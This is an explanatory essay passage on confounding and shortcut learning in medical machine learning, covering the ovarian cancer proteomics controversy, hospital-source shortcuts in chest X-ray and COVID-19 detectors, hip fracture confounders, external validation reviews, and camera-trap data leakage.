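The team chose its features with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (Baggerly, Morris and Coombes, 2004) describes the steps. The program started with 1,500 random sets of between five and 20 m/z values. For a set of N values, it rescaled the intensities to run from 0 to 1 and treated each blood sample as a point in N-dimensional space. It then took the samples one at a time, adding each to an existing cluster if one lay within 0.1·√N and otherwise starting a new cluster. Each cluster took the label of the majority of its members, and the set's fitness was the number of training samples whose own label matched their cluster's. The program combined parts of the fittest sets and repeated the process for 250 generations.

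There are nearly 7 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose five values out of 15,154, so a search like this can find almost any difference between two groups. Petricoin and colleagues knew that the spectra contained electronic and chemical noise, but argued that the fitness test would eliminate it. That is true of noise unrelated to the diagnosis. But fitness depends only on labelling samples correctly, so noise that differs between the groups because the laboratory handled them differently passes the test as easily as a protein from a tumour.

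### The first result

Petricoin and colleagues had samples from 100 women with ovarian cancer and 100 without, and used half of each group for training. The best pattern consisted of the intensities at m/z 534, 989, 2111, 2251 and 2465. On the held-out half, it correctly classified all 50 cancers, including all 18 at stage I, and 47 of the 50 normal samples. The program put the held-out set's other 16 samples, from women with non-malignant diseases, in a "new cluster", neither cancer nor normal, and the team counted these as correct.

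The published counts differ slightly. The original paper lists 46 of 49 normal samples correct and 17 women with other diseases, one of whom the program called normal. According to Baggerly and colleagues, that woman later turned out to be normal, which gives 47 of 50 and 16 of 16. Baggerly's lecture slides, *The Analysis of Proteomic Spectra from Serum Samples*, give 46 of 50, probably a slip. By either of the other counts, there were three false alarms among 66 women without cancer, a rate of about 5%.

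That rate would still be too high for general screening. If one woman in 2,500 has the disease, as Petricoin and colleagues estimated, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 125 false alarms for every cancer found. The researchers recognised this problem. In the press release *Protein Patterns May Identify Ovarian Cancer*, senior investigator Lance Liotta said the most important next goal was validation in large trials at several institutions.

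### Three datasets

The team posted its spectra online, which few groups did at the time, and soon added two more datasets.

| Dataset | Samples | Chip | Preparation | Posted form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 cancer, 100 normal, 16 other disease | H4 | By hand | Background subtracted |
| 2 | Same samples as dataset 1 | WCX2 | By hand | Background subtracted |
| 3 | 162 cancer, 91 normal | WCX2 | By robot | Raw |

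Baggerly, Morris and Coombes, biostatisticians at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, tried to reproduce the results but succeeded only with dataset 3. The posted versions of datasets 1 and 2 had the smooth background signal removed, an irreversible step. The published method did not work on the remaining signal, so the *Lancet* result remained unchecked.

When Baggerly and colleagues plotted all 216 spectra in dataset 1 side by side, the 16 from women with other diseases looked completely different from the cancer and normal spectra, which looked much more like each other. The 16 did not stand out in dataset 2, which used the same blood on a different type of chip, but their dataset 1 spectra closely resembled the spectra in dataset 2. Baggerly and colleagues concluded that the laboratory had changed its procedure partway through the first experiment, perhaps by switching chips.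 They also checked whether someone had posted the wrong files, but none of the 16 matched its counterpart in dataset 2 number for number.

The *Lancet* paper had described cancer and control samples as intermingled on the same chips. If the procedure changed for these 16, the program may have put them in a new cluster because of the chip rather than the disease. Excluding these samples hardly affects the headline accuracy, since 47 of 50 is 94%, but it removes most of the evidence that the pattern could distinguish cancer from other illnesses.

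The five features reported for dataset 2 also failed to separate cancer from normal samples in dataset 3, although both datasets used the same type of chip. Corresponding peaks in the two datasets differed in mass by more than 1%, compared with the instrument's stated accuracy of 0.1%, but correcting for this did not improve the separation. The most useful feature reported for dataset 3, at m/z 435.46, correctly classified 238 of its 253 samples by itself. Dataset 2 had a valley instead of a peak at that position, and the two groups were not clearly separated there.

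These failures are weaker evidence of bias than they may seem, partly because the dataset 2 signal had hit the detector's maximum around m/z 435 and subtracting the background distorted it further. MDedge's *Controversy Erupts Over Proteomics Studies* also reports Petricoin and Liotta's reply that they had changed the machines and methods between datasets on purpose and would have been surprised if the spectra had stayed the same. But a hospital test has to keep working when a laboratory replaces a technician with a robot, so the failures still counted against the claim that the patterns were ready for use.

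### Perfect separation from noise

The strongest evidence of bias came from within dataset 3. Baggerly and colleagues found that a straight line could separate all 162 cancer samples from all 91 normal ones using only the intensities at m/z 2.79 and 245.2. A singly charged ion at m/z 2.79 would weigh less than three hydrogen atoms, while the lightest amino acid in proteins weighs 75 on the same scale. The reading at 2.79 comes from the instrument, possibly before it has started to record stably.

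The noise region served as a negative control, a part of the data where a classifier should do no better than chance if the laboratory treated both groups alike. Blanking out the vehicle in a radar image works the same way. Perfect accuracy in the noise region means that the two groups' samples were handled differently. This does not prove that every other difference between the groups is false, but researchers would have to distinguish a real cancer signal from a handling difference that could affect the whole spectrum.

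Sorace and Zhan, in *A data review and re-assessment of ovarian cancer serum proteomic profiling*, had independently reported nearly the same pair of values in 2003. They compared cancer and normal samples at each of the 15,154 m/z values with a standard statistical test. At 3,591 of them, the difference was so large that chance would produce it less than once in a million tests. Sorace and Zhan would have expected about 0.015 such values if the groups had not differed. The largest differences were all below m/z 500.

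Some of the low-mass differences could still be biological. Sorace and Zhan noted that some researchers had found raised levels of lysophosphatidic acids, fatty molecules with masses of about 400 to 600, in patients with ovarian cancer. Another group could not confirm that these molecules had diagnostic value, and suspected that laboratories had spun the blood differently. Sorace and Zhan also built a rule that used only values above 2,000, and it found every cancer in their test set with two false alarms. This might mean that real cancer signals exist at higher masses, or that the bias affects those masses too. They warned that any rule from this dataset, including their own, might detect the bias instead of the disease.

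### Eighteen values chosen at random

In 2003, Wei Zhu and colleagues chose 18 m/z values that separated cancer from normal samples in dataset 2 and reported that the same 18 separated the groups perfectly in dataset 3. This looked like a successful test on new patients and seemed to answer the doubts about reproducibility.

Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, offered a simpler explanation. Dataset 3 was so easy to classify that 18 values picked at random also gave near-perfect separation. Sorace and Zhan's count helps to explain this, since almost 24% of the m/z values differed strongly between the groups. The chance that 18 random picks would miss all of them is 0.763¹⁸, or less than 1%.

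The differences also reversed direction between datasets 2 and 3 at 13 of the 18 values, so a signal that was higher in cancer samples in one dataset was higher in normal samples in the other. A protein that a tumour releases into the blood should not do this. A rule that had learned its directions from dataset 2 could not be expected to work on dataset 3, so the perfect score probably depended on learning them again from dataset 3's labels. Zhu's team later reported that they had not performed the analysis as described.

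This case shows how a test on a second dataset can mislead. Dataset 3 contained new patients, but sample handling was so strongly linked to diagnosis that almost any set of features could pass. The chosen features should have been compared with random ones, which they did not clearly outperform.

### The original team's reply

Petricoin's team published a rebuttal in 2004. Its best argument was that they had placed cancer and control samples in random spots on each chip of dataset 3, so drift in the machine could not have caused the differences between the groups. If so, the difference at m/z 2.79 would need another explanation. But when Baggerly and colleagues checked the team's website in December 2004, it described the samples as "not randomized" so that the team could evaluate the effect of robotic automation. The rebuttal also did not address the 16 odd spectra in dataset 1, where the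 team had also claimed to mix the samples randomly.

The team also argued that the low-mass signals might come from small molecules that biologists did not yet understand, and that m/z values below the range of the calibration proteins were unreliable. Baggerly and colleagues agreed that nobody should base a diagnosis on such values, but noted that the original team had done so. Baggerly's group had used the values only to check for bias, which does not require exact masses. They accepted that low-mass biology was poorly understood, but said that a weak, isolated signal at m/z 2.79 was too light even for a small molecule. Without the claim of randomisation, the differences elsewhere could be due to biology or bias, and the data could not show which.

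The team said that it calibrated the machine before every analysis. Baggerly and colleagues did not dispute this, but showed that the m/z values in the posted files were the software's factory defaults. They suspected a mistake in exporting the files, which they had also made themselves. Near the largest peak, the m/z values were off by about 2.5% in dataset 3 and 3.9% in dataset 2. These errors could have led anyone using the posted masses to identify the wrong proteins, but poor calibration does not explain why cancer and normal samples differed within a dataset.

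In *Importance of Communication Between Producers and Consumers of Publicly Available Experimental Data* (2005), Liotta, Lowenthal and colleagues complained that people who analyse public data without talking to its producers can reach the wrong conclusions. Their complaint was fair, because only the laboratory knew when and how it had run each sample. However, publishing the run order with the spectra would solve the problem better than private conversations, and Baggerly and colleagues called for a reporting standard that included run order.

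### Controls first, cancers afterwards

The original team also urged its critics to look at newer data from a higher-resolution spectrometer. The run order in these data was even worse. The laboratory had measured all the control samples before any of the cancer samples, and the machine had started to break down towards the end.

The effect was visible in the spectra. Near m/z 8602, the signal was higher in cancer samples, as the team had reported. Another peak, about 80 units lower, was high in the healthy women and the first half of the cancer patients but low in the second half. A failing machine could explain a change halfway through the patients more easily than cancer could. According to MDedge, Petricoin acknowledged that the machine had failed on the third day but said there was no convincing sign of damage to the cancer data from the day before. Even if those data were sound, the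 laboratory had still run the cancer samples after the controls.

The team replied that it had planned this order and had never claimed to have randomised these samples. This reply answers any charge of misreporting, but the planned order makes the scientific problem worse. The team had reported that its patterns identified every cancer with no false positives, and a classifier could have achieved this by detecting whether a sample was run early or late.

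### Why random splitting could not help

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 controls and then 100 cancer samples. One reading is unrelated to cancer but rises by 0.02 with each sample as the machine drifts, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the cancer samples come 100 places later, so their mean reading is 2 higher. A rule that classifies every reading above the midpoint as cancer is right about 80% of the time. If 25 such readings from each sample share the drift but have independent noise, averaging them cuts the noise to 0.2, and the rule is right about 96% of the time.

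A random split leaves this result unchanged, because the training and test sets both contain controls run early and cancers run late. Sorace and Zhan showed this by randomly splitting dataset 3 five times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Each of the five rules classified every sample correctly. Splitting the high-resolution data by day would not solve the problem either, because holding out the day the controls were run would leave no controls to train on.

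Shuffling the 200 samples before the run would break the link between diagnosis and run order. The average positions of the two groups would then typically differ by about eight places instead of 100, and their average readings by about 0.16 instead of 2. The rule would score within a few percentage points of 50%. The drift would still add noise to both groups, but a protein that really differed in cancer patients would differ at any point in the run. With a shuffled order, a breakdown on the last day would also have affected both groups.

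Shuffling the run order cannot remove differences that exist before the samples reach the machine. In dataset 3, the women with cancer were 60 years old on average and the controls 47, and menopause usually occurs at about 51. A classifier could therefore have detected age or menopause even if the samples had been run in a perfectly random order. Blood from different clinics can also differ because of how staff collected, spun or froze it. For these reasons, Baggerly and colleagues wanted to hide which group a sample belongs to from everyone who handles it, from the nurse onwards.

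Correcting the readings afterwards cannot make up for a poor design. If all the cancer samples were in later runs, subtracting the difference between early and late runs also subtracts any real difference between cancer and control. Khang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology*, describe a similar loss in a single-cell study by Yong and colleagues, who were looking for rare premalignant cells that closely resembled their normal neighbours. Standard batch correction reduced the differences between batches but also merged the rare cells with the normal ones. Khang and colleagues warn that many correction methods assume a similar mix of cell or patient types in every batch, an assumption that the ovarian data did not meet.

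### What happened to OvaCheck

Correlogic Systems, a Maryland company, made the software for the *Lancet* study, and its president and chief scientist co-wrote the paper. According to The Scientist's *Rethinking Clinical Proteomics*, Correlogic licensed two large laboratory companies, Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp, in late 2003 to market a blood test called OvaCheck.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where Petricoin worked, approves medical devices but had generally not regulated tests that a laboratory develops and runs itself. In February 2004, the FDA (2004) told Correlogic that the agency had no record of reviewing the test. In March, the agency wrote to both laboratory companies that it was unsure whether their tests needed its review (*Letter to Laboratory Corporation of America*, 2004; *Letter to Quest Diagnostics*, 2004).

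In July, the FDA's *Letter to Correlogic Systems, Inc* (2004) classed the software as a medical device because its purpose was to diagnose disease, but left the laboratories' testing service unregulated. Correlogic therefore needed premarket approval, which requires evidence that a device is safe and effective. The agency gave legal reasons and did not mention run order or the disputed spectra. Within weeks, Correlogic decided to move the software in-house to avoid applying for approval, as FDAnews reported in *CORRELOGIC ALTERS OVACHECK TO AVOID PMA SUBMISSION* (2004).

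In 2005, Correlogic was still negotiating with the FDA. Its chief executive, Peter Levine, told MDedge that the dispute was "purely academic", because OvaCheck now used a different spectrometer and different signals. Faults in the old datasets did not prove the new test was faulty, but the company had not released its validation data, so outsiders could not check whether it had avoided the same mistakes.

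OvaCheck never reached the US market as planned. *Lessons from controversy* (2005) links the delay to concerns about whether the approach was reproducible, while The Gray Sheet's *Correlogic's OvaCheck* reports that Correlogic pulled back after the FDA demanded approval. Correlogic later obtained the CE mark needed to sell a test called OvaCheck in Europe and looked for a distributor there. That version measured eight proteins to estimate whether a lump already found in a woman's pelvis was malignant, rather than to screen women without symptoms. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) identifies OvaCheck as the test among its case studies that had not advanced to clinical use.

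## X-ray models tested at other hospitals

Baggerly's group had to look for bias within the ovarian cancer data. Researchers can check chest X-ray models more directly, because several hospitals have released very large collections of images. They can train a model on images from one hospital and test it on images from another that supplied no training data (an external test), or on held-out images from the training hospital (an internal test). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) compared the two for pneumonia in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, and believed they were the first to do so for neural networks in radiology.

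### Three hospital systems

The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

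Zech and colleagues split the NIH and Mount Sinai data by patient, with 70% of patients for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, so no patient's X-rays appeared in more than one set. The Indiana X-rays had no patient identifiers, but the team used them only for external testing of the pneumonia models. Each model was a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, the same architecture as the well-known pneumonia detector CheXNet. The team trained one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table shows their AUCs.

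| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained at NIH scored 0.750 on NIH's own held-out X-rays but 0.695 on Mount Sinai's, and the one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on Mount Sinai's but 0.717 on NIH's. The pooled network had the largest drop, from 0.931 on X-rays from the two hospitals it had trained on to 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. All three drops were statistically significant. The two single-hospital networks also scored lower on the Indiana X-rays than on their own hospitals', but chance could explain those differences.

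A fall from 0.931 to 0.815 matters a great deal for a screening test. When the team set the pooled network to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled test set and 77% of those from Indiana.

### Ranking X-rays by hospital

The pooled network's AUC of 0.931 was also well above its AUC within either hospital, 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. The difference came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals. Within each hospital, the pooled network scored about the same as a network trained only on that hospital's data, so pooling had hardly improved its ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones in the same hospital.

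After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, the team calculated how well the hospital alone could predict pneumonia. Their condition-only baseline ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the images, and its AUC was 0.861. It scored this high because about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with only about 20% of those without it. If you draw one X-ray from each group at random, then 73% of the time the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the ranking is right. In another 25% of draws, both are from the same hospital, and a tie counts as half right. Together these give an AUC of about 0.86.

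When an X-ray with pneumonia and one without came from the same hospital, the pooled network scored the one with pneumonia higher 73% of the time at NIH and 81% at Mount Sinai. To reach an overall AUC of 0.931, it must have done so about 98% of the time or more when the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without came from NIH.

Zech and colleagues trained another neural network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It made 14 mistakes on 30,450 held-out X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, an accuracy of over 99.9%, and was right on 95.6% of Indiana's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but hiding it would not have stopped the network from recognising the hospital. The team divided the network's view of each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each sufficient to identify NIH with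 at least 95% certainty.

None of this proves that the pooled network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.862 on the pooled test set, although it had never seen an NIH X-ray and so could not have learned that NIH patients rarely have pneumonia. A likely reason is that Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Fluid around the lungs showed in 46% of its X-rays, compared with 12% at NIH. A network that only recognised signs of illness would tend to rank Mount Sinai's X-rays higher for pneumonia risk.

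### Changing the prevalence on purpose

Zech and colleagues varied the link between hospital and pneumonia in an experiment. They drew five collections of patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every collection, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates for men and women. Only the share of cases from each hospital differed. In the balanced collection, 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia. In the others, the rates were 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, or 9.9% and 0.1%.

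The team then trained a new network on each collection, with the same split of patients into training and test groups as before. They tested each network on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals and on the same Indiana X-rays each time. The "hospital only" column in the table shows the AUC from using the hospital's name alone at those prevalences, calculated by counting pairs as before.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital only | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
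|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the internal and external scores were almost the same. As the team strengthened the link between hospital and pneumonia, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. This suggests that the link caused the gap, because the researchers set it themselves and held the hospitals, the network design, the number of patients and the overall prevalence constant. The experiment also answers the objection that the internal score rose only because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and their X-rays looked worse. If that were so, moving the pneumonia cases to NIH should have lowered the score, but it still rose, though by less.

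The experiment also changed how many pneumonia training cases came from each hospital. In the most extreme collections, 99% came from one hospital. That imbalance could make a network less accurate in Indiana even if it didn't use the hospital as a shortcut, but it would not explain a higher internal score. The Indiana scores are also imprecise, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals of 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest-scoring one. The experiment therefore gives much firmer evidence that the link between hospital and pneumonia inflated the internal score than that it made the network worse.

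### Other reasons for a lower external score

The original comparisons are harder to interpret than the experiment, partly because the three sets of labels were produced differently. In Indiana, people read the radiologists' reports and assigned labels by hand. NIH used a program with handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues hand-labelled 405 reports and used them to train a program, which counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. This definition of pneumonia was broader than the other two, so even a network that learned it perfectly would have scored lower at NIH.

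The patients also differed. All of Indiana's X-rays were of outpatients, whose pneumonia may be milder and harder to see than that of Mount Sinai's inpatients. An external score can be higher than an internal one if the new hospital has clearer cases or more accurate labels.

Indiana also had only 39 pneumonia cases. The confidence interval for the Mount Sinai network there ran from 0.674 to 0.838, which includes its internal score of 0.802, so the study could easily have missed a real fall. The pooled network still had the highest score of the three in Indiana, at 0.815 (confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885), so a hospital choosing among them would have had no reason to avoid it. Its internal score was a misleading forecast, but training on data from two hospitals may still have helped.

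Building a separate model for each hospital would not remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient portable X-rays from its emergency department ones with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the inpatient images and 32.8% of the emergency ones. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

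### Hip fractures and matched test sets

Several of the same researchers then examined shortcuts within a single health system. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture, from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai. The data also included five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital-process variables, including the scanner, the technician, the date, and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

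A model given only the X-ray predicted each of these variables better than chance. Its AUC was 1.00 for telling apart the two most common scanner models, 0.98 for the scanner's manufacturer, 0.79 for the priority mark and 0.78 for the fracture itself.

The hospital-process variables known at the time of the scan predicted fracture better than the X-ray did, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray did not improve the prediction. A doctor who suspects a broken hip is likely to order an urgent scan, and patients with different symptoms may go to different departments with different scanners, so the records partly reflect what the doctor already suspected.

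To test whether the image model relied on such traces, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set but not the model. They kept all 207 test X-rays with a fracture and combined them with a similar number without one. For a matched test set, they went through the fracture X-rays one at a time and matched each to the remaining X-ray without a fracture that was most similar on the chosen variables. If both groups come from the same mix of scanners, knowing the scanner no longer helps to predict whether there is a fracture.

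The image model's AUC was 0.77 when the comparison X-rays were chosen at random. Matching on age and sex alone lowered it only to 0.76, so that check would not have revealed how much the AUC depended on other variables. Matching on all five patient variables lowered it to 0.67. When the researchers also matched on the hospital-process variables, it fell to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), so the model was probably doing little better than guessing.

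The team's method probably made this result more extreme. They ran the X-rays through a network pretrained on everyday photographs, without retraining the whole network. They then reduced its 2,048 output features to the ten combinations that varied most between X-rays, and fitted a simple formula to those ten. The scanner's model predicted eight of the ten better than any other recorded variable did. The formula's inputs therefore contained a lot of information about the scanner and perhaps very little about a thin crack in a bone. The training data also contained only 572 fractures, and shrinking each image to 299 by 299 pixels removed fine detail.

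Badgeley and colleagues applied the same kind of test to the results of a better-built hip fracture detector, which Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random test set and a fully matched one. Gale's team had first trained a network to find the hip joint and crop the image around it, which removed most of the surroundings, and had kept the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They also had about twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12% and more carefully checked labels. The Adelaide records had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding, but the unchanged AUC suggests that the model relied little on the variables that were available.

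Badgeley and colleagues accept that a system working alone could benefit from hospital-process information. But a doctor who combines the model's score with facts they already know, such as a recent fall, can unknowingly count the same evidence twice. The researchers simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient variables as if the two were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A single model trained on both the image and the patient variables reached 0.86.

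### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In Zech's data, pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. The link between source and diagnosis was much stronger in the training data of several published COVID-19 detectors, where all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector to find out what it had learned.

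DeGrave and colleagues built their first dataset in the usual way. The positives were 408 X-rays from an online collection of journal figures and web images, and the negatives were the same 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech's team had used. They meant the second dataset to be fairer, so they took both its 1,596 positives and its 96,270 negatives from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, though from two separate collections made at different times. They kept each patient's X-rays together when they split the data.

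The network trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out X-rays from that dataset but lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish ones. The network trained on the Spanish dataset also did well on its own held-out X-rays and poorly on the first dataset, so taking both classes from one region had not solved the problem. A grouped split could not have served as an internal check, just as it could not for the ovarian cancer samples that the laboratory ran after all the controls. The researchers also could not have trained a network to ignore the source, because in these data it would have had to ignore the diagnosis too.

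DeGrave and colleagues tested some of the other explanations that Zech's study had left open. Simpler models lost as much performance as the large network, so excess complexity was not the cause. They also tested whether the gap in performance came from a difference in what the labels meant. Journals tend to print X-rays with visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

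They then looked for the cues the models were using. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where the disease is, but frequently highlighted the left-right markers. They also highlighted arrows, other annotations and the edges of the image. A second method used a pair of networks that learned to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed markers and changed the image borders.

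A heat map shows only where a network is sensitive, so the team also edited the images. When they swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell almost 300-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size 1,000 times rarely had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative X-ray, where they usually appeared in the positive ones, raised its odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images and could be smaller for others, but they show that details with no medical meaning could determine the network's answer.

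DeGrave and colleagues also warned that a model can pass an external test by using a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at both new and familiar hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a model can rely on it without its score dropping. Zech's team had made a similar point about collapsed lungs. Doctors treat them with a chest tube, so a network that detects the tube may work in every hospital but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Because some shortcuts carry over, DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their model's performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on such shortcuts.

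Later work suggests that the main problem was taking positive and negative X-rays from different sources. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to detect particular shortcuts in COVID-19 collections. In COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither shortcut. One of these was BIMCV, the project that supplied the positive X-rays for DeGrave's Spanish dataset, which suggests that the problem in that dataset came from combining them with negatives from another source.

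### How often scores fall

Most radiology models score lower on external tests, but for many the drop is small. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 published algorithms with both internal and external scores. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that 81% scored lower externally. The AUC fell by 0.10 or more for 24% and by between 0.05 and 0.10 for another 24%. It changed by less than 0.05 for 47% and rose by more than 0.05 for the remaining 5%. The true losses may be larger, since researchers may be less likely to publish a model that fails. Yu and colleagues advise caution about models that do better externally, because the external data may be unrepresentative or overlap with the training data.

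A more recent review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), found smaller falls. It included six studies published since 2022, all using CT or MRI scans, and left out X-rays. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03. The AUC of a network that separated COVID-19, influenza and normal chest scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and the accuracy of one that classified bone lesions at several hospitals fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. Six studies are too few to show that the field has improved.

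One of the six shows that a model can perform as well externally on one measure but much worse on another. A detector of broken necks found 85% of fractures internally and 86% in an external group of older accident patients, but its false alarm rate among patients without a fracture rose from 6% to 30%. Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in the spine or poorer scans, neither of which would be a shortcut, may have caused the extra false alarms.

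Chest X-ray networks did much worse in a systematic comparison by Rafferty and Rajan (2025), *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. They trained seven kinds of network on each of four public collections and tested them on all four. The collections were CheXpert (Stanford), MIMIC-CXR (Boston), ChestX-ray14 (NIH) and PadChest (Spain). They split the data by patient, used only X-rays taken from back to front, and scored the networks on six labels that all four collections share, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart and "no finding". Averaged over the seven networks, the AUCs were as follows.

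| Trained on | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test | ChestX-ray14 test | PadChest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Networks transferred fairly well between ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, though the two hospitals are on different continents and use different languages. They transferred badly between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The same program had labelled both of those collections, so differences in labelling software cannot explain the drop in performance. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network that identified the source collection almost perfectly. But the networks tested across hospitals were each trained on images from one institution, so they could not learn differences in prevalence between hospitals, as Zech's pooled network could.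 They may have used cues that vary within a hospital, such as tubes and pacemakers, or they may have performed badly on images that another hospital had shrunk and adjusted differently. Scores as low as 0.51 make the second explanation at least as likely as the first.

Internal scores were a poor guide to which network would do well on another hospital's X-rays. ResNet101 and ResNeXt101, both trained on MIMIC-CXR, had nearly identical internal AUCs of 0.872 and 0.875, but on PadChest they scored 0.860 and 0.485. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network only once, so the difference may be due as much to chance as to network design. PadChest also had only 48 X-rays of collapsed lungs after filtering, which leaves about five for the test set, and the AUC for that label makes up a sixth of the average.

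Commercial products vary widely too. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*, describes a study that ran seven companies' software on chest X-rays from the same 5,235 patients. The products found between 20.8% and 77.8% of the lung cancers. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* (2026) reports that all seven had the CE mark needed for sale in Europe, and gives a cancer rate of 1.4%. The best product therefore found about 56 of some 72 cancers and the worst about 15. These figures do not show whether the products did worse than in internal tests, and part of the spread may come from companies choosing different cut-offs between missed cancers and false alarms.

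Buyers often get little help from published evidence in predicting such differences. *Eleven Takeaways from New Analysis of CT-Based AI for Lung Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2026) describes a review of the studies behind 16 CE-marked products for detecting lung cancer in CT scans. More than half of the studies had no data from multiple centres, and only a quarter used scans from more than one CT device.

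## Wildlife cameras moved to new locations

Ecologists monitor wild animals with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when they detect heat or movement. Sorting the pictures by hand is slow, so many projects use an image model to identify the species. They usually train the model on pictures from existing cameras and then use it at new ones, where the background, vegetation, lighting, camera angle and mix of species may all differ.

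### Backgrounds and bursts

A fixed camera can produce thousands of pictures of the same trees and rocks. Suppose foxes pass one camera every night and deer pass another. The rule "this rock means fox" works only at the first camera. In the earlier notation, the camera is the collection condition c, and P(y|c) varies from camera to camera, as the pneumonia rate did between Zech's hospitals.

Many cameras also take several pictures each time something sets them off. The pictures in such a burst show the same animal in nearly the same pose. If a developer assigns each picture to the training set with probability p, a test picture from a burst of k pictures has at least one near-copy in the training set with probability

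1 − (1 − p)^(k−1)

If 80% of pictures are randomly assigned to training, the chance that a test picture has at least one other picture from its burst in the training set is 96% for bursts of three and 99.8% for bursts of five. A model can then score well by memorising individual bursts. Keeping each burst entirely in either the training set or the test set prevents this, but the two sets still contain the same backgrounds.

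### Ten familiar cameras and nine new ones

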